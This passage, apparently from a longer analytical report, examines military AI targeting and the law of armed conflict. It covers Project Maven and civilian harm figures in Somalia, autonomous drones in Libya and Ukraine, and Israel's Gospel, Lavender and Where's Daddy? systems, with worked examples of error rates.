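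Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the assessment concentrated on whether the troops had acted reasonably and did not properly examine whether they had killed civilians by mistake. The troops could have acted reasonably and still killed civilians by mistake. Retired Major General Dana Pittard, who had helped lead the fight against Islamic State in Iraq, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves from the approaching van, but also that a driver who hears shots in the dark would naturally keep going. The second burst is harder to defend, because the van had stopped and the case against the men now rested on the direction they ran and an unexplained explosion. The US manual did not yet require commanders to presume that people were civilians when in doubt.

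### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. For his investigation, Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The table gives the figures that Bot Mutiny reports from The Intercept's version, along with deaths per strike and ratios calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
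|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The remaining 19 deaths came from a higher average death toll per strike.

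That higher toll could be due to chance, because the numbers are small. About nine of the 64 strikes in the earlier period, or one in seven, involved civilian casualties. If four more of them had, the share would have been one in five.

The totals also depend on which reports Airwars accepts. Common Dreams quoted Airwars's running total for Somalia since 2007 as 92 to 167 civilians killed, but the two minimum figures in the table add up to 104. The gap might be due to different standards for weakly sourced reports or to later additions to the records. By 2023, US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had acknowledged killing only five civilians there in almost 17 years.

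The greater difficulty is that the rules for US strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which allowed looser wartime targeting rules. Previously, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let commanders lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Retired Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept in 2019 that the standard of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically", and that Africa Command then carried out strikes it would previously have ruled out. Africa Command disputed his description of its standards.

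Other counts are lower than Airwars' but show when the increase began. The Intercept reported 14 US strikes in 2016 and 47 in 2018. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 35 air and drone strikes in 2017, and Common Dreams gives 63 for 2019. Strikes therefore more than doubled in 2017, though Maven was in the country for at most the last month of that year. Airwars' "before" period also combines more than a year under the old rules with about nine months under the new ones. Comparing those nine months with 2018 and 2019 would remove the most obvious distortion, but it would not account for the growing use of private contractors or changes in the fighting.

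Nobody outside the military could say which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon seldom discloses it. The special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so some strikes in the "after" period probably didn't use it. Shabibi accepts these limits and says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The comparison still bears on the claim by Maven's supporters that AI reduces civilian harm. After an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the military had put AI on drone feeds sooner. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", which the 2024 accuracy figures contradict, at least for labelling objects. If Maven had made strikes in Somalia much safer and nothing else had changed, civilian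 harm per strike should have fallen, but it didn't. However, looser rules would be expected to increase harm, so Maven might have prevented some deaths even though the average was higher. The Somali figures therefore neither support nor refute the claim that AI reduced harm.

They also do not show whether Maven increased harm by enabling more strikes. Its aims included finding more targets and speeding up attacks, so it could have contributed to the increase in strikes, but looser rules would also have increased them. A later comparison may be even harder. According to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, Africa Command counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

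### The El Buur strike

On 1 April 2018, an American drone attacked a pickup truck near the Somali town of El Buur. The truck was carrying al-Shabaab members and several other people, including Luul Dahir Mohamed, a 22-year-old woman, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. The strike is unusually well documented because The Intercept (2023) obtained the military's investigation and interviewed the family. No public evidence links Maven to the strike, although the software had been in Somalia for about four months. The case shows how analysts working from drone video could fail, and so what any software would have had to improve on.

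The team had watched people get in and out of the truck and logged them as adult males. Its members disagreed about whether there were four or five passengers. Their most experienced analyst counted six after reviewing the video several times, and Somali officials said there were seven. After the first missile, the team saw what it thought was one survivor running from the truck and fired again. The survivor was Luul, carrying Mariam, and the second missile killed them both.

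Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. The unit's investigator soon concluded that a woman and a child had died, but the command did not admit it publicly until April 2019. It blamed the delay on a reporting error.

The investigator found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement and that nothing in the procedures had caused the misidentification. He said the biggest factor was the pressure the team had felt to strike as quickly as possible. Some team members had no experience of analysing drone video, and the unit kept no record of how long analysts had worked in a given region.

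If those findings are right, the procedures allowed an inexperienced team to rush an attack without agreeing on how many people were in the truck. As with the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries, following military orders did not show that the attackers had taken every feasible precaution. The second missile needed its own justification because the first had changed the situation and left someone in the open. Sarah Harrison, a Pentagon lawyer at the time, said that policy still required "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed, and asked why the team had not reassessed this before firing. Her account suggests that the 2017 changes had not abolished that standard everywhere. A later review by the Biden administration reportedly found that commanders in some countries had applied it only to women and children, and had used a lower standard for men.

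Reliable software might have helped the team count the people getting into the truck. Recognising a woman and a child is harder than marking a person, although a former drone analyst told The Intercept that the difference should have been obvious to people in daylight. The military withheld the images, so outsiders cannot check this. The team did not reassess before the second missile. Software would not have done this for them, and it would have helped only if they had stopped to consider its output. The investigator recommended that senior analysts remind each shift that accuracy is more important than speed. The Intercept found no indication that anyone had acted on this recommendation.

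## Weapons that select their own targets: Libya and Ukraine

In Somalia and Syria, Maven's software marked objects on a screen, and people decided whether to fire. Some attack drones in Libya and Ukraine carry recognition software, and in a few reported cases the software may have chosen the target with no person watching. The evidence ranges from an ambiguous passage in a UN report to computers that investigators found inside wrecked drones.

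### Three degrees of autonomy

In the simplest arrangement, a pilot watches live video from a first-person-view (FPV) drone and steers it all the way to the target. If a child runs into view, the pilot can turn the drone away, provided the picture is good enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that cheap analogue cameras make it hard for a pilot to be sure of a target, especially at night.

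In the second arrangement, an operator chooses the target and software keeps the drone pointed at it. According to a report in the German newspaper Bild, relayed by OSINTukraine (2025), videos from Ukraine's Azov corps show the operator's view. The software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around objects it has already recognised. Once the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the target turns red.

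In the third arrangement, people set an area and a type of target, and the software finds a particular object and attacks it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts only this arrangement as an autonomous weapon, and excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already chosen. The definition does not require AI. Landmines meet it, as do some ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and Patriot's automatic mode probably would too.

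| Arrangement | Who chooses the particular target | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator steers throughout | Operator | The drone usually misses or crashes |
| Software holds a chosen target | Operator | The drone can finish the attack on that target |
| Software selects the target | Software | The drone keeps searching and may attack anything that fits |

The second and third rows differ in how precisely the operator has chosen the target. An operator who clicks on a truck has chosen that truck, while drawing a box around a village chooses only a place. One drone may offer several modes, so it is impossible to tell from an explosion alone which mode was in use.

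### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In early 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish military support, drove the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (S/2021/229), a report to the UN Security Council, linked an autonomous weapon, the Kargu-2, to that offensive. The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone from the Turkish company STM that can wait over an area before diving into a target and exploding.

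The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the main passage from the panel's report. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

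The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 ever chose a target in Libya. It lists the Kargu-2 and larger, remotely flown drones as alternatives, joined by "or", so either kind could have made any given attack. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do without a data link to an operator, but an operator might still have controlled it on every mission.

The passage also does not show that an autonomous attack killed anyone. The panel wrote that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties while both kinds of drone harassed their retreat, but did not say how many each kind caused. A Verge article from the time, reprinted in the ICRC's casebook, noted that the report never states outright that autonomous drones killed people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, likewise treats the episode as a "possible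 use" of such weapons.

STM, the Kargu's manufacturer, has described the drone as using machine learning to classify objects and so "select and engage targets", according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. But after the UN report attracted attention, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The statements could both be true if the button starts a search, but they conflict if the operator has to see the particular target before pressing it. Outsiders cannot tell which he meant.

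Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unconventional weapons, told Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* that the use of AI was potentially new, but that older weapons had already attacked without a person choosing each target. Using the drone autonomously would not have been unlawful in itself. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. A supply convoy is a harder case, because an ordinary lorry is a military objective only while it serves the fighting, and the software would have needed some way to detect whether it did.

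### What drones have done in Ukraine

Much of the AI in Ukraine's drones performs only part of an attack. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes software that recognises and tracks targets and steers the drone over the last stretch, but typically does not carry out the whole attack.

During Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airbases, some drones lost contact with their pilots. AI then took over the flight and the drones detonated at their targets, according to Ukrainian security agents cited in the newsletter article *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Ukraine estimated that the raid destroyed at least 13 aircraft worth $7 billion. The software may have been essential to some of those hits, but people had apparently already chosen the targets. The same article describes small swarms that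 coordinate among themselves under a single pilot. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer said. By January 2026, drones that could finish an attack without an operator were increasingly common at the front, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian developer who owns a drone company, told New Scientist about a 2024 test of a much more autonomous "Terminator Mode" that left the drones with no video feed or other link. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten quadcopters took part and that he made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said his company had not repeated the test.

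If he is right, these were probably fully autonomous weapons, and they killed people two years before anyone outside Ukraine heard of them. But the account comes from one man, who sells drones, and Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The drones sent back no video, so they could not have shown whom they killed.

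Russia's V2U drone can reportedly search for, recognise and attack targets without a communication link. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) adds that it has attacked groups of people, including at markets. This source is an AI-generated summary in an incident database and gives no dates or places for the attacks, so it is only a lead to follow up.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

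In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence The New York Times gathered from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wrecks that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the station was not encrypted, so experts could open the stored pictures of the terrain that helped the drone stay on course. They could also read code that they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

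The missing antenna and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but not that software picked the target, because a drone can also fly without a link to coordinates entered before launch. The claim that software picked the target depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

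According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to that station, and its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank there by itself. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank. The deaths may therefore have come from a navigation failure, even if the recognition software worked as intended.

A petrol station is normally a civilian object, although it can become a military objective if an army refuels there. Meduza's account mentions no military use of this station. If there was none, the attack was aimed at a civilian object before the software did anything, and a perfect hit on the propane tank would have been just as unlawful. Autonomy affected the last part of the attack, when nobody could see who was standing nearby or stop the drone.

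Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Ukraine told reporters that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is also testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza says no deaths have been reported from the attacks in Crimea.

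The Zaporizhzhia strike probably also appears, unnamed, in a November 2026 report on civilian harm from the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. In the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), Jan Egeland refers to at least one documented case in which a drone with onboard AI apparently selected a target without human oversight. Zaporizhzhia is the closest match, because the report covers Ukraine but not Libya, and Kokhanovskyy's test concerned soldiers. If that is the case he meant, the information came from the same Ukrainian investigators through The New York Times, so the council's mention is not independent confirmation.

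### How jamming removes the person who could cancel

An FPV drone needs one radio signal for the pilot's commands and another to send video back. A jammer blocks these signals with radio noise. The drone is often more likely to lose its link near the target, because troops protect their vehicles and positions with jammers and because a low-flying drone may lose its line of sight to the pilot. An army can lose many drones in the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has found something to attack.

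Software that keeps a drone locked on a target the pilot has chosen solves much of this problem, but it doesn't help if the drone loses contact before the pilot chooses one. That is a further incentive to let the software search for targets as well. Radio silence also makes the drone harder to detect, and one person can launch many drones without having to watch a screen for each.

The link between operator and drone also carries the order to stop. Without the link, an attacker may be unable to meet the duty under Additional Protocol I to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An operator who receives no images from the drone may never learn that something has changed, and one who learns of it another way still can't send the order to stop.

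Older weapons such as artillery shells can't be called back after launch either. But a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers only half a kilometre in the 30 seconds a shell might be in the air, compared with 20 kilometres during a 20-minute search by an autonomous drone. The attacker's information at launch is usually still a fair guide to where a shell will land, but it may be almost useless for predicting who will be on a road when a drone gets there.

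The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because that is the last moment when anyone can make the legal judgements. It acknowledges that views differ on this, but expects the user to have judged the legality of every possible strike by then. It also wants people to be able to monitor such weapons and intervene. Weapons that don't allow this would need an effective way to destroy or disable themselves.

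Armies on both sides also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* describes as immune to interference. The pilot can still see the video feed and turn the drone away. The cable can snag or break and limits where the drone can go, so it won't suit every mission. Where it would work, though, there is some force in the ICRC's view that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to use another feasible weapon if it would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm.

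### What recognition software has to get right

Recognition software typically scores each object on how closely it resembles a target, and treats anything above a set threshold as a match. Camouflage lowers the scores of real targets. An army can respond by lowering the threshold, but then the software will mistake more civilian objects for targets.

Suppose an area contains 10 enemy armoured vehicles and 200 civilian vehicles. The software recognises 9 of the armoured vehicles and misidentifies 2% of the civilian ones, or 4, as targets. Of the 13 vehicles it would attack, 4 (31%) are civilian. The enemy then covers its vehicles with netting, and the software recognises only 5. The army lowers the threshold for identifying a target until the software recognises 8, but it now misidentifies 5% of the civilian vehicles, or 10. More than half of the 18 vehicles it would attack are civilian,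 although it still correctly rejects 95% of civilian vehicles.

The vehicles in that example look different from one another. The ICRC gives a harder example, in which soldiers use ordinary utility trucks and fleeing civilians drive trucks of a similar shape. Better cameras would not solve this, because a soldier's truck is a military objective due to how it is being used, and the evidence of that use may be what is inside it or where it was an hour ago.

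People are harder still for these weapons to classify. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to fire it. Some states regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others regard it only as a request to talk. A wounded soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds, and might lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for medical help. The ICRC warns that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury, especially in swarms, may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

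Soldiers can surrender to a machine if people are watching. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes Russian soldiers who surrendered to a wheeled Ukrainian drone carrying 138 pounds of explosives. They held up cardboard signs, and drones overhead filmed them. A person watching could understand the signs even though no developer had anticipated them. A drone in Kokhanovskyy's Terminator Mode had no person watching who could read such signs.

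Developers have offered little to help a commander judge these risks. In its description of the Kargu, STM explains how the drone classifies objects but not how often it gets them wrong. Kokhanovskyy spoke about reliability only in terms of killing: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A commander would also need to know how often the drone attacks people it should spare, and from his description it isn't clear that it would spare anyone. No developer of the drones described here seems to have published a false-positive rate from combat.

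### One engagement after the link is lost

In a hypothetical case, a brigade is trying to stop ammunition from moving along a ten-kilometre road. Its scouts have seen enemy soldiers using a common model of utility truck. At noon, the brigade launches a drone with software that recognises that model. If the drone loses contact, it will search the road for up to 40 minutes and attack the first match.

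At 12:10, the operator sees soldiers loading shells into one of the trucks and marks it as the target. Two minutes later, a jammer cuts the operator's link to the drone. The drone follows the truck until it disappears under some trees, then starts searching again. At 12:20, headquarters learns that a nearby village has begun to evacuate along the road. At 12:25, the drone finds a truck of the right model and dives at it.

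An attack on the first truck would have complied with the rule of distinction, because the operator had seen soldiers loading it with shells and destroying it offered a definite military advantage. The attack would still have complied after the link was lost if the software had kept tracking the same truck for a few more seconds, but the operator could no longer have stopped the attack if a bus had pulled up alongside.

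Nobody has made that judgement about the second truck, which might be carrying shells or a family with its furniture. The brigade's responsibility depends mainly on what it could reasonably have expected at noon. If civilians used the road, they could foreseeably trigger the drone, and the ICRC would regard launching it as an indiscriminate attack, even if the second truck turned out to be full of ammunition. The brigade would have a much better defence if it had watched the road for a week, seen only military traffic and had no reason to expect an evacuation.

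At 12:20, the duty to cancel should take effect because headquarters now knows that civilians are on the road. But the Protocol requires only what is feasible, and the brigade has no way to contact the drone, so the failure to cancel may not by itself be a breach. The stronger criticism concerns the brigade's choices at noon, when it could have set the drone to disable itself on losing the marked truck, or used a fibre-optic drone if the distance allowed. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a failure to take feasible precautions. With the safer setting, the brigade would have lost a drone and some ammunition would have got through, but the law may require it to accept those losses.

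### The case for tightly limited autonomy

The brigade's drone was risky because it searched a public road for a civilian type of truck. The same technology could be lawful under tighter limits. A drone that searches an enemy airbase for ten minutes and attacks only one known type of military radar could harm civilians in far fewer ways. The ICRC accepts part of this argument. It notes that armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. It would permit autonomous weapons to attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, with limits on area, duration and the number of strikes.

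Supporters of autonomy can also point out that human control does not guarantee a lawful attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) documented at least 45 deliberate Russian drone attacks on civilians and civilian objects in two neighbourhoods of Kherson between June and December 2024. The city's authorities counted 30 deaths and almost 500 injuries from drones between May and December. Software that accepted only tanks as targets might have spared these people, but an army that intends to attack civilians is unlikely to install it. Comparing such software with human pilots is therefore more useful for armies that are trying to obey the law and worry about mistakes caused by tired pilots and blurred pictures.

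One objection is that these limits are hardest to keep under jamming, which is where the drones are most useful. A brigade has to observe an area to confirm that it has no civilians, and jamming interferes with observation. Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation, in which case a drone has to work out its position another way, such as by comparing the ground with stored pictures. If it gets its position wrong, it may leave the permitted area without anyone knowing. A time limit is easier to enforce because a clock needs no outside signal. Limiting the type of target works well for tanks but badly for trucks, because civilians use trucks too. Even a drone that attacks only tanks might kill a crew that has climbed out to surrender.

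The ICRC therefore wants a treaty as well as limits set by each commander. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would restrict the rest to places without civilians. The ICRC argues that states disagree about how far existing law already requires these rules. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern and there were new calls for a ban, according to OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026).

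Compliance with any such rule would be hard to check from outside, because the limits on area, time and target type are settings in a drone's software. In Zaporizhzhia, experts could look for these limits only because the drone's computer was unencrypted.

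## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza: Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use software to find buildings and people in Gaza that officers may then decide to attack. The software is used earlier in the targeting process than in Zaporizhzhia, where it apparently controlled only the last part of an attack, after people had chosen the place. Reports describe three IDF systems: Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, Lavender rates people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy? signals when a tracked person is home.

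Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? drew wide attention during the war that began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Most of the evidence about the systems comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the first two investigations with its partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) described Gospel, based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed the other two systems, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war.

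*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The investigations support each other on several points, though some officers may have talked to more than one outlet.

### What each system reportedly does

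Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines satellite images, intercepted messages and other data to suggest places to investigate. According to The Washington Post, its image recognition could search years of satellite pictures for tiny changes that might reveal a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. A former military leader said this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the "target bank", a store of targets ready for attack. Officers told +972 Magazine that Gospel also recommended bombing the homes of suspected members, including junior ones, of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

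Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. In earlier wars, the air force ran out of valuable targets within weeks. The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or almost 430 a day. In the 2014 war, it attacked at most 6,231 in 51 days, or about 120 a day.

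Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. People familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

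Human Rights Watch thinks the software uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the algorithm a list of known members and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The algorithm finds traits the known members share, then looks for them in everyone else. It has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch based this on a 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who described a tool for "finding new terrorists". He did not name the tool, so it may have been Lavender or another built on the same technology.

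Where's Daddy? was one of several programs that tracked people the army had already marked. When a tracked person appeared to enter the family home, the program alerted an officer, who could mark the house for bombing. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

### What the IDF confirms and denies

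*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) confirms that the IDF uses Gospel and Lavender. It describes both as aids for analysts and calls "completely false" the claims that they select targets autonomously or that the IDF uses them to break international law. It does not mention the Where's Daddy? system.

| System | What the IDF confirms | What the IDF denies | What rests on anonymous officers |
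|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | It suggests objects for an analyst to investigate | That it selects targets or can be the only basis for one | It recommended the homes of junior members, and review could be brief |
| Lavender | It cross-references intelligence about members of armed groups | That it is a list of people approved for attack | It marked about 37,000 people, and some units treated a mark as enough |
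| Where's Daddy? | Nothing by name | Any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes | It sent alerts when marked people came home, so that aircraft could bomb them there |

In November 2023, the IDF's spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF now says that the tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both statements could be true if "target" meant a proposal in 2023 and means an approved target now, but the earlier wording makes the software sound much more central to producing targets.

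The accounts conflict more sharply on Lavender. The IDF told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" and denied using any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Soldiers and officials similarly described it to Kingsley as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. A database can also contain scores, so calling Lavender a database doesn't contradict the other accounts. But the IDF's denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which an officer described ranking people and choosing a threshold.

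The reports on Where's Daddy? have some support from outside +972 Magazine. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function, but confirmed no other technical details. Kingsley describes a similar method, in which software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address and, when the two roughly matched, flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to find out whether they had located a wanted militant.

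### How officers say they used Lavender

Before the war, according to +972 Magazine, the army bombed individuals in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers spent a long time identifying each one. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. Officers could research a few dozen commanders by hand, but not tens of thousands of junior fighters.

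Four of the magazine's sources said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. One of them, a senior officer identified as B., said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold for marking someone. The IDF denied that such a list of people to kill existed.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The sources said the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why each person had been selected or examining the raw intelligence. For junior targets, officers only had to check that the person was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups' military wings had no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

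The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own work. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of supporting intelligence from human sources or analysts. Two people said the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that it was sometimes enough that the target was male.

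Kingsley found that units differed in what they required to confirm someone as a militant. Some officers did so only after hearing the person talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said a listing in Lavender was enough in their units. The IDF denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

+972 Magazine's sources also disagree about timing. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. Others said that approval for automatic use of the lists came after about two weeks, and that tracking expanded to everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks into the war. Officers in different units may have seen different parts of the campaign. The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, and nobody has published how many of them the IDF attacked.

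### Two meanings of a 10% error rate

If Lavender was 90% accurate, its 10% error rate could mean that 10% of the people it marked were not militants, or that it marked 10% of the people who were not militants.

If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were not militants, Lavender misidentified 3,700 people and correctly identified 33,300.

A hypothetical population of one million people includes 30,000 militants and 970,000 non-militants. If Lavender marked 90% of the militants and 10% of the non-militants, it would mark 27,000 people correctly and 97,000 wrongly.

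| | 10% of marks are wrong | 10% of non-militants are marked |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 37,000 | 124,000 |
| Correct marks | 33,300 | 27,000 |
| Wrong marks | 3,700 | 97,000 |
| Chance that a marked person is not a militant | 10% | 78% |

The results differ so much because non-militants outnumber militants by about 32 to one in this population. To keep wrong marks to a tenth of the total, the software could mark at most about 3,000 of the 970,000 non-militants, or 0.3%.

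The reported test almost certainly measured the share of Lavender's marks that were wrong. According to +972 Magazine, staff took a random sample of people the system had selected, and Ynetnews also describes random sampling and confirmation of Lavender's predictions. To measure the share of non-militants it marked, staff would have needed to know how many people in Gaza were not militants and how many of those Lavender had marked. That reading would also imply 97,000 wrong marks, more than the 37,000 on the whole list.

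Even so, 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, which would be roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The threshold is a bigger problem. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. People with lower scores are more likely to be wrongly marked, so a test at a high threshold is a poor guide to the error rate among them. For example, if 90% of the first 20,000 people on the list were militants but only 60% of the next 17,000 were, the full list would contain 8,800 wrong names, or 24%, although a test of the first 20,000 would have found only 10%.

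The figure of 33,300 correct marks is a reason for caution because it exceeds Israel's estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, which +972 Magazine reported in 2023. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but so could a loose definition of membership. It would also be surprising if software found nearly every member of groups that try to hide.

Each rate is relevant to a different legal question. A commander deciding whether to attack one marked person needs to know the share of marks that are wrong. If it were 78%, the person would probably be a civilian, and no commander could reasonably attack without much stronger evidence. If it is 10%, the mark is substantial evidence of membership, but the commander must still do whatever is feasible to resolve the remaining doubt. The share of non-militants wrongly marked measures the danger to the population as a whole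 and helps show whether the method can tell fighters from civilians at all.

Legal writing can confuse the two. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that using software with an extremely high false positive rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human operators don't correct the errors. He defines that rate as the share of non-targets wrongly classified, but in his examples he calculates it as the share of marked people who are not targets. In the hypothetical population of one million, the first would be 10% and the second 78%.

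### Who counts as a lawful target

In an Israel Law Review article, Wolf uses the reports about Lavender and Where's Daddy? as an illustration, without accepting that the IDF used the systems as described. He divides verification into stages. The attacker decides which kinds of people are lawful targets, then whether a particular person is one of them, and finally whether the person about to be attacked is that individual and where he is. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage. Otherwise an army could meet the duty by carefully establishing that a factory is military, even if it then bombed from so high that its pilots hit a similar-looking civilian one.

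People first decide which groups they may attack. The IDF's rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. A junior fighter can therefore be a lawful target, even asleep at home. One of the officers who criticised the campaign to +972 Magazine called this "clearly permitted".

It is difficult to decide who belongs to the group. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers, civil defence workers and officials, most of whom are civilians unless they fight. According to Kingsley, the IDF's targets also included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. A lookout who reports troop movements takes a direct part in the fighting, but that is much harder to say of a money changer, whose work is usually several steps away from any attack.

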